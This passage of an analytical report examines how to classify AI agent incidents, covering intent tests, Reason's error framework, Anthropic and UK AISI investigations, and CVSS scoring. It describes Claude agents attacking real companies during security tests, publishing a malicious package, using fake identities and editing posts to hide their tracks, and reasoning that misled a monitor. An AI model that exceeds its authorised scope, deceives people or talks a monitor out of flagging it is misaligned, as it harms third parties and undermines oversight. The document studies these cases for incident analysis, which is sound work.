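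Ward and colleagues turn this kind of check into a second definition of intent, which doesn't require access to the agent's beliefs or utilities. An investigator changes the situation to guarantee an outcome and observes whether the agent's behaviour changes. In one demonstration, GPT-4, now an old model, told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user's message added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended aspirin. By this test, the model had intended to get the user to seek help.

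The main objection to this test comes from another demonstration by Ward and colleagues. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text containing instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, the model refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest two better explanations. The added sentence may have made the model recognise what the text was, or it may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive.

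The result also depends on the choice of model. In the disk example, suppose the analyst compares the deletion with removing a different, harmless folder, with a penalty of 2. That alternative also frees the space and scores 8, so guaranteeing the space changes nothing. The result is now that the agent intended to save effort. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intentions depend on the model and that people may disagree about which model is right.

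The behavioural definition also attributes intent to very simple systems. A thermostat passes a simple version of the test because it stops heating when the room is already warm. Ward and colleagues say that their definition fits best when a system reliably picks the best action under every change to its situation, and they are unsure how far language models do this. The definition is most useful for a narrow question, such as whether an agent was seeking the credentials or only came across them, but it can't establish how much blame the agent deserves.

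### Errors, violations and the substitution test

Safety investigators have long had to judge conduct after accidents, usually to prevent the next one. Reason, a British psychologist, distinguished errors from violations. Errors include slips and lapses, where the action does not go as planned, and mistakes, where it does but the plan was wrong. In a violation, a person knowingly departs from a safe procedure, typically without intending harm. Reason puts sabotage, where a person intends both the act and its bad consequences, in a separate category.

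This distinction applies fairly well to agents. If an agent refers to a test table in its reasoning trace but its command deletes the live one, that is a slip. If it relies on an outdated list of servers, that is a mistake. The agents that noted the limits of their task and entered Hugging Face anyway committed violations. The categories don't match the working definitions exactly, because misbehaviour also covers an agent that overlooked a limit it should have noticed. Reason would call that an error, possibly a negligent one. Since errors and violations need different fixes, a record of misbehaviour should include whether the agent noticed the limit.

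After finding a violation, Reason asks whether the procedures were available, workable, intelligible and correct. If they were not, he calls it a "system-induced violation" and looks for the cause in the organisation. An instruction that has been lost from an agent's summarised history was not available to it. Some tasks in OpenAI's test may have had no solution, so the rules may not have been workable, but that does not excuse breaking into another company.

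For errors, Reason recommends the substitution test, which he credits to Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines someone with comparable training and experience in the person's place, seeing events as they looked at the time. If the replacement would probably have done the same, blaming the individual achieves nothing and hides faults in the system. Reason also suggests asking the person's colleagues whether they could be sure they would have acted differently.

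With an agent, it is unclear who the replacement should be. Another copy of the same model is the most obvious choice, but also the worst. Nearly all the agents that had already spent hours on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. If human professionals had all done the same, we would suspect their circumstances. But copies of a model share their training, so their agreement may only show that they share a flaw. A model from another developer is a better comparison, though it may have learned similar habits from similar data.

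A competent human is the best comparison for judging what an agent was authorized to do. A professional security tester with orders to break into one program would not take that as permission to enter another company's servers. A fair comparison gives the imagined human exactly what the agent had, including any gaps in its instructions. It is still imperfect, because an agent can lose an order when software shortens its memory, and it starts a job from a page of text, while a person brings years of experience. If a human would have noticed a problem that the agent did not, this supports saying that the agent should have known, but it does not explain why the agent missed it.

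The leniency in Reason's approach transfers less easily to AI agents. He wanted organisations not to punish honest errors, so that pilots and engineers would keep reporting them. In his foreword to GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from an international aviation safety network, he wrote that organisations using such methods judged only about 10% of the acts contributing to incidents culpable. He offered that figure as a general indication, and it describes people who might lose their jobs. An agent does not need the same protection, but the engineers who must report its actions do. People still disagree about which acts are culpable, even when humans commit them. An interviewee on the patient-safety site PSNet objected that what seems just to one person can seem deeply unjust to another.

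Decision charts based on Reason's work also tend to end at a single box. NHS Improvement's guide for health service managers, for example, ends its questions about a staff member once there are signs of substance abuse, though it still calls for a wider investigation. Reason himself wanted investigators to apply his chart separately to each unsafe act. That suits incidents involving AI agents, where an engineer's error in setting permissions and an agent's violation of an instruction may be hours apart.

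### What a classifier can record

People who disagree about whether machines have intentions can still agree on most of an incident record. For each significant act, it can hold:

- who gave the instructions, and whether anyone had planted or altered them;
- what harm, if any, a person asked for;
- what the developer and deployer knew beforehand, what they checked and why they went ahead;
- what limit applied to the agent, and whether the text in front of it included that limit;
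- what the agent wrote about the limit, if anything;
- what the agent was trying to achieve, which effects were incidental, and how investigators found out.

The wording can stay neutral too. An entry for the Hugging Face incident might read: "Agents instructed to attack a test program entered another company's servers. Some wrote that their instructions did not cover this. They were mainly looking for information about the test's scorer. Investigators found no evidence that a person ordered the intrusion. It is not established whether staff foresaw it." Someone who believes that only people have intentions can read "looking for" as shorthand for a pattern in the agents' commands, while someone who defines intention by behaviour can read it literally and propose an experiment to check it.

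## Testing what the agent knew when it acted

Anthropic tested how well its own agents understood what they were doing, and the results led it to revise a label it had already published. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The company judged these intrusions closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, blaming how people had set up the tests more than how the models behaved. Six weeks later it withdrew the main reason for that judgement.

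### The label of 30 July

All three cases came from capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the agents that they were in a simulation with no internet access and had set no limits on where they could search. But the agents could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments.

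In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get what it needed from its fictional target, found a real company with almost the same name and attacked that instead, extracting credentials and user data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that programmers install most Python software from. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model lost its assigned target partway through, looked for others and broke into an unrelated company's application, but stopped after recognising that the company was real.

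There was a good case for the milder label. Anthropic had misinformed the agents and told them to attack something, and such exercises often include realistic details to make the test worthwhile. An agent that trusts its operator's description and attacks what it believes is a simulation seems to have caused an accident. Two facts in the July post counted against this label. Opus 4.7 had carried on after recognising that a system was real, and Mythos 5 had written early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". But Anthropic explained both by what the agents believed, and its evidence for those beliefs was the agents' reasoning traces.

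*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published on 9 September 2026, changed the verdict and added a fourth case from January. In that case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented this, and it eventually broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic's July search had missed a set of transcripts that included this run. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

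The September assessment attributes the intrusions to two faults in the models. One is "biased reasoning", which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify what the model is already doing. The other is "recklessness", which means continuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about belief "based solely on what Claude said it believed". To replace those claims, it used four methods, most extensively on Mythos 5.

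### Reading the reasoning trace

The trace of Mythos 5's 1,881-action run shows that the agent considered whether the internet was real. At action 81 it wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", but one action later it decided that it was probably in a simulation. When security scanners installed its package, it described them as scripted actors in the exercise. Five times, it responded to signs of a real system by noting that its next step would work either way, although none of those steps was itself harmful.

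As Ezell and colleagues noted, a trace does not always reflect what produced an action, and an agent's justifications can mislead whoever reads them. Anthropic found an example when it ran one of its monitoring systems, a Claude model, over the transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the agent's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. The agent's claim to be in a simulation had led the monitor to conclude that nothing was wrong.

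Human investigators could be misled in the same way, so it makes sense to judge an agent's actions before reading its explanation of them. An explanation that excuses the agent also needs more checking than one that counts against it. In the Hugging Face case, agents wrote that their instructions did not cover the company and entered its systems anyway, which counted against them. Mythos 5's trace, by contrast, mostly excused what it was doing.

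Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each output from the agent's tools, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the agent clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three actions, or about 1% of the total. In 72% of its actions it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and in 27% it did not address the question.

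This comparison shows that the model could recognise the evidence, but it probably exaggerates the bias. Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each output was real, whereas nobody asked the agent. The operator had also falsely told the agent, but not the copies, that there was no internet access, which gave the agent a legitimate reason to expect a simulation. A fairer control would give a fresh copy that statement along with each output. Some of the gap would probably remain, because the agent took hundreds of actions to look for a phone number and for cryptocurrency to pay for one, which is a strange thing for an exercise to require.

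### Asking questions

An investigator can also stop a recorded run at any point, insert a question and see how the model answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. The figure had dropped to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the agent published the package around action 1,400, although the evidence that the internet was real had not become weaker.

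The answers also varied with who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, but in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not see. Anthropic considers this a small effect. When the model acknowledged possible harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it took back the acknowledgment and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

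In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead with that much risk, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. It had received no new evidence, but a lower figure would make going ahead easier to justify.

An agent's answers about what it knew can depend on how it is questioned. Anthropic found that a general question such as "What's going on?" often drew a different answer from a direct question about the internet. A question may also lead a model to consider an issue for the first time, in which case its answer shows what it could have worked out rather than what influenced it when it acted. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is unreliable, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

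### Changing the evidence and running it again

Resampling avoids some of these problems. Investigators re-run the model from a chosen point in the transcript, often after editing the evidence, and see whether its actions change. If an agent attacks only because it thinks the target is fake, good evidence that the target is real should make it stop.

In replays with Mythos 5, Anthropic edited the outputs just before the agent committed to its plan, adding details such as genuine security certificates. The share of replays in which the agent wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. In one replay, the agent wrote that the registry looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

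A plainer statement had a much larger effect. When Anthropic added a line telling the agent that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the agent never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. This is evidence in the agent's favour, since being certain that the target was real deterred it from attacking. But deterring it took far more evidence than it had in the actual incident.

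Anthropic also tested a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The time since the reminder made a great difference:

| Turns between the reminder and the decision | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

After three turns, the reminder was still in the text the model was working from, unlike the instruction that OpenClaw lost when it summarised its history, but it had lost much of its effect. Ignoring it would still be misbehaviour under the working definition, but an incident record should give a rule's position in that text as well as its wording. Otherwise, a developer who reads that the rule was present might conclude that the agent deliberately defied it.

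Resampling has limitations. Edited evidence may look unnatural, and when a replay continues for several turns, a Claude model has to simulate the outside world's responses. Replays also start after the agent has already done questionable things, so they may partly measure its tendency to continue a pattern. Measuring that tendency is reasonable when explaining one incident, but the results are weak evidence of how the same model would behave from a clean start.

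### Looking inside the model

Interpretability tools examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Anthropic used two such tools. A natural language autoencoder converts activations into a paragraph describing them, and the template lens measures how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a particular word.

The autoencoder's description contained a signal that the environment was real for 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5's reasoning called it simulated. The template lens showed that words of doubt, such as "probably", were slightly more prominent when the agent wrote about a simulation than in comparable text. These results suggest that the agent may have been less certain than it sounded.

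The interpretability results are weak evidence, as Anthropic says. An autoencoder can make things up, and a score for a single word is hard to interpret. In about 4% of Mythos 5's answers to questions, the autoencoder consistently produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". These phrases might indicate a hidden motive, or they might only describe the text accurately, since the model was writing an argument for continuing at the time. Removing all the interpretability results would not change the label.

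Anthropic says it trusts reasoning traces and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them. This is a little surprising given how its July label went wrong. The resampling results deserve more weight when judging what an agent knew, because they compare its behavior under different conditions and do not depend on what it says about itself.

### Placing the agents on the intent ladder

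Anthropic uses "recklessness" to describe a tendency in behaviour, but on the intent ladder it means knowingly taking a serious risk. The company's finding therefore does not automatically put all its models on that rung. The legal scale also grades a person's state of mind separately for each important fact, such as whether property belongs to someone else, which is useful here because the agents made different mistakes.

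| Agent | What it wrote about its target | What reliably stopped it in replays | Closest rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated, after briefly considering that it was real | A plain statement that the system was real | Recklessness |
| Research model | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company | Reasoning, inserted by investigators, that the target was real | Negligence |
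| Opus 4.7 | Real, but included in the exercise | A direct statement that access was prohibited | Negligence about permission, possibly recklessness |

Mythos 5 recognised the risk when it chose its plan. It wrote that uploading the package would be wrong if the internet was real, and it often acknowledged that possibility when asked. Its later answers were more confident, but an agent is not innocent just because it talked itself out of a danger it had already noticed. Knowledge, the next level up, would require practical certainty. Adding one more line confirming that the system was real ended the original attack, which should not have happened if the agent had been certain all along.

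The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and found some genuine oddities, but it gave too much weight to the signs of a simulation. It classed 31% of the evidence as real, while separate copies classed 66% as real. When Anthropic replayed this period, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time. Its mistake was unreasonable but apparently sincere, which fits negligence best.

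In July, Anthropic presented this model's decision to stop as an encouraging sign. In replays from that point, the model ended the attack within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original decision may have been luck. It ended the attack every time when investigators inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the company was real. This suggests that its main problem was failing to realize this, rather than realizing it and not caring. Given a clear way to abandon the task, it also did so in every replay soon after losing its original target.

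Opus 4.7, by contrast, said 89% of the time that it was dealing with a real company when asked, but it also said 75% of the time that it had authorisation. The replays support the conclusion that its mistake was about permission, not reality. With a registration record for an established business added, it acted against the company 67% of the time, compared with 69% without it. A notice on the company's system prohibiting access reduced the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining actions were reading pages or data. A direct note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

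The grade for that mistake depends on which evidence one uses. In replays, Opus 4.7 questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time, which suggests that it overlooked the issue. But when Anthropic asked it to weigh the possible explanations, it put the chance that the target was an unrelated company at 25% on average. A human security tester who saw a one in four chance of attacking an unrelated company and carried on would be reckless. Since nobody asked the agent to weigh the explanations during the run, negligence is the safer classification.

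The early version of Opus 4.6 belongs at the same level. It almost never considered that it might be attacking an outsider, although its attempts to give up are a mitigating factor.

All four cases are misbehaviour under the working definition, including those graded as negligence. The operational failure and a decision Anthropic made in training also belong in the same record, under the organisations' conduct. Anthropic had produced a version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, but it chose a version without them. Its tests showed only a small difference in alignment, and staff found the chosen version more usable. Anthropic now calls this choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

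### The UK institute's incident

On 28 July, two days before Anthropic's disclosure, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report*, published a week later, covers 122 runs of a security exercise by seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

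In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the change. When someone challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

Unlike Anthropic, AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, so the agents had less reason to assume everything they reached was fake. But AISI had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe the exercise could not be solved within its limits. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that the companies and AISI had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

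AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, says it is "uncertain" how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The reasoning trace supports this caution. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent wrote that GitHub was probably "genuinely real" but still treated the developers as part of the exercise. Its attempt to cover its tracks does not settle the question either. It must have expected a reader to object, but that reader could have been a scripted character in the exercise.

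### Telling the agent that its target was a real person

AISI published its follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), on 23 October. During long runs, summaries replace an agent's history, as in the OpenClaw case. The researchers edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code.

The agent's own summary had described real people as "personas", so the researchers first replaced such wording with neutral terms. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They ran 25 replays at each level of information, using another model to simulate the internet so that nothing reached the outside world. They also asked the tested model questions about the same situation.

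After about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every replay. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays.

Timing may explain why this result differs from Anthropic's finding that one plain sentence stopped the PyPI upload. Anthropic put its sentence in the latest output, immediately before the decision, while AISI put its additions in a long summary at the start of a replay of up to 50 turns. The agent had also already begun dealing with the maintainer. Both differences would weaken the effect of a warning if Mythos 5 behaves as it did with the reminder about scope.

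The prohibition's failures are disturbing, but it did work in 22 replays. Mythos 5 usually acted differently when given a direct order, whereas facts about the target changed what it said. Opus 4.7 also responded more to orders than to facts. An incident record should therefore distinguish an agent that ignored evidence from one that ignored a prohibition, even though both may count as misbehaviour.

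Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was fake, and identified 15 types of argument they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, for example, it pointed to a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the maintainer's project, though many human programmers keep such files. Sometimes it argued in a circle that the target must belong to the exercise because a proper exercise would never involve attacking a stranger. It gave such arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

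The researchers conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", driven by the aim of finishing its task. They found that every invalid argument favoured a simulation and none favoured a real maintainer. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real and people who know the right answer are less likely to notice bad arguments for it. The replays are better evidence because they do not require anyone to judge the quality of an argument.

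Models other than Mythos 5 also acted against their own stated judgement. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models, all of them Claude.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day. The company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). This differs sharply from July, when the company described its own incidents in terms of operational failure. The phrase also implies a judgement about what the agent knew or should have known, because few people would call lying to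 a character in a game dishonest.

### Reasons for doubt

The samples are small. If an agent attacks in 3 of 25 replays, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. If it attacks in all 25, the rate could be as low as 86%, which would hardly change the conclusion. A more basic problem is that these replays all start from the same incident. They are good evidence of what Mythos 5 tended to do in that situation, but even a larger sample would be poor evidence of how often it would get into a similar one.

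AISI addressed this with 100 simulated scenarios with varied circumstances. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 8% or less for each of the other six models. These results suggest that the July incident was not a one-off, although all the scenarios were security exercises.

AI models also did much of the grading. Anthropic says it could not check every classification by hand and has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates. A grader that is too strict should be about equally strict with and without the edited evidence. AISI used Claude Opus 5 to run the simulations and classify the results, and Opus 5 was also one of the models it tested. A moderate number of grading errors would not change the central finding about Mythos 5, but it might change small differences between models.

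A more difficult problem is that models may suspect a test. A model that thinks the internet is fake may attack more freely, so simulations could exaggerate the danger. But simulations could also hide the danger, because a model that thinks its alignment is being tested may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs in AISI's scenarios. Newer Claude models raised it far more often and also attacked less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. This disagreement matters less for labeling an incident, since the label concerns the model that acted, than for deciding whether to record the problem as fixed.

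Finally, the investigators had a stake in the results. Anthropic's revision is more credible because it went against the company's own interest. Anthropic also published the PyPI transcript so others could check its reading. Its claim that newer models are better deserves more suspicion. AISI is independent of the developers, but it was investigating an incident in its own test, and a finding that the model behaved badly makes AISI's decisions look less important. It had at least described those decisions frankly in August.

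Both organisations sought an outside view from METR. By 9 September Anthropic had signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts and staff for eight weeks, with the option to extend. AISI was still sharing its transcripts with METR when Järviniemi and colleagues published their findings. METR does not seem to have published a report on either set of incidents by early December 2026, so the case for calling them misbehaviour still rests on work by the organisations involved.

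## Scoring severity with CVSS, the scale for software vulnerabilities

The severity of an incident has to be judged separately from whether the agent misbehaved. Security teams already score the severity of software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, a US-based non-profit association of incident response teams, owns and maintains it. US executive orders and the security rules for credit cards rely on the main public database of CVSS scores, according to *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026).

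CVSS rates vulnerabilities, which are flaws that someone could exploit, rather than events. A flaw's base score stays the same after someone exploits it, whatever the damage. The EchoLeak demonstration harmed no known customer, but the flaw behind it would have the same base score if attackers had used it to expose a million people's files.

### The version 3.1 formula

Version 3.1 has three groups of metrics. Base metrics describe qualities of the flaw itself, which FIRST calls "constant over time and across user environments". Temporal metrics cover things that change, such as whether a fix exists, and environmental metrics adjust the score for one organisation's circumstances. The last two groups are optional. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) found that only 55% of surveyed CVSS users used them at work.

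| Base metric | What the analyst decides | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | From where someone can exploit the flaw | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (the last two rise if scope changes) |
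| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person must take part | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether damage spreads beyond the flawed component's security boundary | Unchanged or changed; selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How much of each the flaw destroys | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, a page from the US standards agency, gives the calculation. When scope is unchanged, it is

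Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The analyst adds the two results, caps the total at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place. If the impact is zero, so is the score. The bracket has the same form as the probability that at least one of three independent events happens, so a second kind of loss adds less than the first. When scope changes, the analyst uses a different formula for impact and multiplies the sum by 1.08. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

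### Scoring the Replit deletion

To score an event such as "the agent deleted the database" with CVSS, an analyst first has to restate it as a flaw. A fair restatement is that an agent working for an ordinary user could run a command that destroys the live database.

Replit is an online service, so the attack vector is network. A single routine command was enough, so complexity is low. An ordinary user's session had the necessary access, which makes the privileges low, and nobody had to approve the command, so there was no user interaction. The damage stayed within the application, so scope is unchanged. Nothing leaked, but the records disappeared and the application could not use them, so confidentiality loss is none, while integrity and availability losses are high. That gives

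Impact = 6.42 × [1 − 1 × 0.44 × 0.44] ≈ 5.18

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84

The sum is 8.01, which rounds up to 8.1, a high score.

Several of these choices are debatable. The agent issued its command from inside a development session that could already reach the database, so an analyst could just as well call the access route local. That would lower exploitability to about 1.83 and the score to 7.1, even though the same records are missing.

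Availability is even less certain. According to FIRST's user guide, this metric concerns the operation of a service, not access to its data. On a strict reading, emptying the database may not count as a loss of availability, because the database itself may have kept running. When Wunder and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users about this rule, 74 gave the official answer and 112 counted access to data as well.

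| Reading of the Replit flaw | Base score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| As scored above | 8.1 | High |
| User interaction required, because Lemkin had to be using the agent | 7.3 | High |
| Local access | 7.1 | High |
| No loss of availability | 6.5 | Medium |
| Local access and no loss of availability | 5.5 | Medium |

None of these readings is careless, and the lowest is 2.6 points below the highest.

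### Attackers, intent and recovery

Half of the eight base metrics concern how an attacker reaches and exploits the flaw. The official definitions of complexity, privileges and user interaction all refer to "the attacker". Nobody has found an attacker in the Replit case, so the analyst must either treat the agent as the attacker or imagine an outsider who could have caused the same deletion. The change from 8.1 to 7.1 comes entirely from what the analyst assumes about the attacker.

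CVSS has no field for intent. The same weakness would score 8.1 whether an outsider planted an instruction, an agent ignored a freeze, or an agent relied on a server's wrong label. This is sensible for a scale of flaws, because engineers have to fix the weakness in any case. But it also means that a high or low score is not evidence of whether an incident was an attack or an accident.

Lemkin's successful rollback, which recovered the data, doesn't change the base score either. It also leaves the temporal score unchanged, because the temporal metrics cover fixes for the flaw, not recovery of the data. Once Replit had separated its development and production databases, an analyst could have recorded an official fix, which multiplies the score by 0.95 and lowers it from 8.1 to 7.7.

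The environmental metrics come closer to measuring what was at stake, because they let an organisation rate how much it depends on a particular system's integrity and availability. If SaaStr had rated both as low for a project only a few days old, the score would have been 6.0. A hospital with the same flaw would presumably rate them as high. But these ratings describe how much a loss would matter, whether or not one has occurred.

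### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST released version 4.0 in November 2023. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* lists the changes, several of which make scores harder to misread. A score that uses only base metrics is now labeled CVSS-B, while CVSS-BTE means the analyst has added threat and environmental information. A new metric, attack requirements, separates conditions that must already exist in the target from obstacles an attacker has to overcome. The user interaction metric now distinguishes between passive and active interaction.

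The new version also drops the scope metric. Analysts instead rate the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for "subsequent systems", the others that the damage reaches. This suits AI agents because they often hold credentials for several services, so a flaw in one system can do most of its harm in another.

FIRST also dropped the version 3.1 formula. It sorted the possible combinations of metrics into 270 groups, asked experts to compare examples from them, and used the resulting order to assign scores. Combinations within a group get scores by interpolation.

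Version 4.0 includes recovery among its supplemental metrics, along with safety, which covers possible injury to people. An analyst can record whether a system recovers automatically, needs someone to restore it, or cannot recover. Replit's system would get the middle value, since Lemkin had to run the rollback himself. But according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the specification for this version, supplemental metrics "do not modify the final score", so a permanent deletion and a recoverable one can still have the same score.

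### How consistently people assign scores

Wunder and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of individual scorers. In the winter of 2020–21, their 196 participants each scored four of eight flaws from written descriptions, using CVSS version 3.1. The researchers concentrated on the attack vector, user interaction and scope metrics. For each of the five flaws analysed, about 60% of participants rated scope "unchanged" and 40% rated it "changed". Finn's coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random answers, was below 0.1 for all five.

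Participants also disagreed about malicious code that is stored on a web page and runs when somebody visits. Official guidance counts the visit as user interaction, but only 58% of participants agreed, and the coefficient was 0.02.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them put at least one flaw in a different severity category. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) changed category. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of the sample had never read them.

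These numbers probably overstate disagreement about ordinary flaws, because the researchers chose metrics that experts had found troublesome. An earlier survey by Holm and Afridi, which Wunder and colleagues summarise, had 384 participants rate mostly random flaws using CVSS version 2. In 38% of cases, their rating fell in a different severity category from the US government's.

Professional scorers disagree too. Zhang and colleagues compared scores in the US National Vulnerability Database, run by NIST, with those from software makers and other organisations that may register and score flaws themselves. Of the 43,997 flaws that both had scored under version 3.1, 26,931 (61%) had different scores. Some organisations also seem to score inconsistently. The study found 159 groups of Microsoft flaws with the same description, type and affected product. Microsoft had assigned different metrics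 within 75 of these groups, and the US database was inconsistent in 62.

Some of that inconsistency may only be apparent, since companies write descriptions from templates and may leave out differences they know about. Some scores should also differ, because a company that ships software with extra protections switched on can fairly score a flaw lower than the software's original developers do. Zhang and colleagues also found that matters have improved since 2025.

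In one of their interviews, analysts at the US database said that when key information is missing, they may have to assume the worst case. If agent incidents were scored this way, an incident could get a higher severity score because the company disclosed little about it, whereas under Hoffmann's rule for borderline cases the company would get the benefit of the doubt on intent. With both rules combined, the incident would be classified as a very serious accident based on almost no evidence.

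### Where the numbers come from

Nobody derived the weights in the version 3.1 formula from records of harm, although they look like measurements. Spring and others objected in a 2018 paper, summarised by Wunder and colleagues, that the formula was not "empirically or theoretically justified". The security researcher Dave Aitel recommended that paper in a 2019 mailing-list post titled *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*. In *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021), Spring, Hatleback and colleagues added that the scale fails to account for context or for consequences to human life, such as when a flaw is in a medical device.

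NIST (2022) tested the base score equations and acknowledged that no "ground truth" was available. FIRST's experts maintain the equations using their own judgement, and NIST found that the equations represent that judgement. This finding is useful because a formula could easily fail to do what its designers wanted, but it does not show that flaws scored 8 cause more harm than flaws scored 7.

FIRST usually responds to complaints about how companies use CVSS by saying that it measures severity, not risk. Its version 3.1 user guide has a section with almost that title, and its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes base scores as "system-agnostic, worst-case severity". This distinction explains why base scores alone are not enough for a company to decide what to repair, but it doesn't adequately answer Spring and colleagues' objection to the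 formula, because a measure of severity also needs a reason for its weights. It also means that a base score is the wrong measure of an incident, which happens to a particular system and is often much less severe than the worst case.

### Adapting CVSS to AI agents

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, has tried to extend CVSS to agents. It released version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). The premise is that an agent's abilities make an ordinary flaw more dangerous. For example, a flaw that exposes a database is worse if an agent can read the contents, work out what they mean and email them to a competitor.

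An assessor starts with the flaw's version 4.0 base score, B. The assessor then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, including its autonomy, the power of its tools, its memory between sessions and its ability to modify itself. If F is the total, then

Uplift = (10 − B) × (F ÷ 10) × T

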